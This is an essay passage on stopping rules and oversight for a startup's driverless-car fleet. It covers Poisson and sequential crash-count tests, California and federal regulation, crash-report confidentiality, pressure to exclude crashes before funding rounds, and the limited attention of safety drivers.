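A safety case is a prediction, and a stopping rule sets out what the company will do if the prediction looks wrong. Suppose the startup plans two stages and counts every crash that injures someone, whoever caused it.

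| | First stage | Second stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 20 | 100 |
| Duration | 6 months | 12 months |
| Distance | 500,000 miles | 5 million miles |
| Injury crashes expected at the human benchmark | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| The company pulls back at | 3 injury crashes | 10 injury crashes |

Pulling back means returning safety drivers to every car until the company and an outside reviewer understand the crashes. The example uses the national benchmark for surface streets, but a real company should use a local one, which would probably be lower for slow streets in dry daylight.

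The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the chance that each fleet triggers the rule.

| True rate of injury crashes | Chance of stopping in the first stage | Chance of stopping in the second stage, if it gets there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of the human rate | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
| Half the human rate | 1% | 1.5% |
| Equal to the human rate | 6% | 39% |
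| Twice the human rate | 26% | 98% |
| Five times the human rate | 81% | Almost 100% |

The first stage catches most terrible systems but misses about 75% of fleets that are twice as dangerous as human drivers. The second stage misses only 2% of them. A system twice as safe as human drivers has about a 2.5% chance of being stopped by mistake in either stage.

The rule works badly for fleets close to the human crash rate. In the second stage, it stops 39% of fleets that match human drivers and lets through 34% of those that are 25% more dangerous. If the company waits for 13 crashes instead of 10, it stops only 11% of the matching fleets, but lets through 69% of those that are 25% more dangerous and 11% of those that are twice as dangerous. Changing the number of crashes that triggers a stop reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires more miles.

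The rule also limits the harm, however bad the software is, because the second stage ends at the tenth injury crash unless several cars crash before the company can react. A fleet five times as dangerous as human drivers would reach its tenth injury crash after about 12 weeks.

Checking the count after every crash doesn't distort this rule, because a count can't go down again. Betschinske and colleagues describe an alternative, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which also tells a company when it may expand. The company chooses a good rate and a bad one, here half and twice the human rate, and keeps a score:

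score = 1.39 × injury crashes − 2.64 × millions of miles

The 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, because the bad rate is four times the good one, and 2.64 is the difference between the two rates per million miles. The startup pulls back if the score reaches +2.94 and may expand if it reaches −2.94. These limits keep the chance of each error to about 5%. With no injury crashes, the startup could expand after 1.1 million miles, and each crash would add about 525,000 miles. Three crashes in the first 460,000 miles would make it pull back, and a fleet that matched human drivers could reach either limit.

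Neither method is enough by itself, because some single events should stop an expansion regardless of the count. If a car passes a stopped school bus or has a crash that a careful and competent driver would have avoided, the company should find out why before it adds more cars.

### What the law adds

California's 2026 rules require parts of this approach. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that wants to widen its operating domain to update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles. The startup's 100 cars would cover that distance in two days. Covington counts seven kinds of change that require a new approval, including a change in the days of operation. The DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define the term.

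Driverless taxis also need approval from the state's utilities commission. When Waymo expanded in 2025, it had to send the commission a revised passenger safety plan and the DMV's approval.

The rules also give the DMV more information after a launch. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The DMV no longer collects disengagement reports, which it found were of little use for judging safety. It now asks companies to report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. These events are useful for judging a small fleet because they should happen much more often than injuries. The DMV can then restrict or stop a service, as it did when it suspended Cruise's permit.

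Elsewhere, outsiders may have little information. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) explains that a federal order has required crash reports since 2021, but a 2025 amendment lets companies keep important details confidential, including the software version, the driving conditions and the description of what happened. A researcher could therefore count a fleet's injury crashes without knowing whether they began with a new update. State records don't always provide the missing details. Texas crash forms record whether a vehicle was autonomous and its level of automation, but not how the system performed.

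Fung and colleagues propose that companies report minor incidents only as monthly or quarterly totals, as long as the totals stay below a set threshold. A company that exceeded the threshold would have to report in more detail and might have to submit a plan to correct the problem, so the threshold would work like a mild public stopping rule.

No federal law requires a safety case for driverless cars, but two bills in Congress would introduce one. One of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, would be the first federal statute on autonomous vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, and it was still in committee in August. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft didn't require companies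 to submit their safety cases routinely to the government, Smart Cities Dive reported. This is a serious weakness, because a company has less reason to be honest in a document that outsiders may never read.

The BUILD America 250 Act has had broader support, and a House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May, but its safety-case requirement covers only commercial vehicles such as trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that the Transportation Department would have two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then need a safety case showing that an automated truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. The bill would also write crash reporting into law.

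Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Congress was still arguing over the transportation bill in mid-November, when petitioners were urging Democrats to abandon it. The administration is separately developing rules for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026).

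### Dangers too rare for a small fleet

A small fleet limits harm partly by driving few miles, which also limits what the company learns. Passing both stages of the example would be decent evidence about injuries, but 5.5 million miles are far too few to show much about deaths.

The company could learn faster by choosing where to drive. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proposes using the results of each deployment to choose the next environment, and accepting more risk as the estimates become more accurate. In the paper's numerical tests, this made the evaluation shorter and safer. The paper also warns that a company might generalise too much from a few places and stop testing too early.

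Neither approach will reveal a fault that appears once in 100 million miles. The company has to look for such faults in simulation and on test tracks, and keep its stopping rule as the fleet grows. If it drops the rule after the second stage and expands to 5,000 cars, it will lose that protection just when an undiscovered fault could do the most damage.

### When stopping costs money

Suppose the tenth injury crash happens a month before the startup's next funding round. Someone will probably suggest not counting crashes that other drivers caused. Each exclusion may seem reasonable, but the human benchmark includes crashes of every kind. If the fleet is twice as dangerous as human drivers and the company leaves out half of its crashes, the chance of stopping in the second stage falls from 98% to 39%.

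The company should therefore define which crashes count before the launch and give somebody else the power to enforce the rule. Its insurer could suspend coverage of driverless trips after the tenth crash, or a city could make the rule a condition of using its streets. Only publishing the rule would be cheaper, but a company close to bankruptcy might break it and accept the public criticism.

Under this rule, an unlucky run of crashes might destroy a good company, but a founder who believes the cars are twice as safe as human drivers should expect the rule to stop them only about 2.5% of the time. A founder who finds that too risky may be less sure of the cars than the safety case suggests.

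### Supervisors with nothing to do

A cautious company may keep its safety drivers for longer, but this protects people only if the drivers pay attention. California expects them to monitor the surroundings, the vehicle and the automated driving system, and to take over immediately when necessary. This gets harder as the software improves. If a car averages 20 mph and needs help once every 10,000 miles, its driver has to intervene once every 500 hours, which is more than 12 weeks of full-time work. Uber's safety driver was watching television before the fatal crash in Tempe, even though the software in that car was far less capable.

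Aurora's observers raise a similar problem. According to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*, the company said the observers didn't have to follow the usual limits on driving time because the system does all the driving. The observers provide little protection if they have no safety role, but if Aurora does rely on them to catch mistakes, a 1,000-mile trip at 65 mph would require more than 15 hours of attention. The BUILD America 250 Act would count time that remote or fallback drivers spend monitoring a truck as driving time.

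A startup that keeps its safety drivers for another year should therefore budget for shorter shifts or a second person in each car. It should also measure how quickly the drivers react when the software makes a mistake. Otherwise it may pay $10 million a year for supervision that catches few of the software's mistakes.
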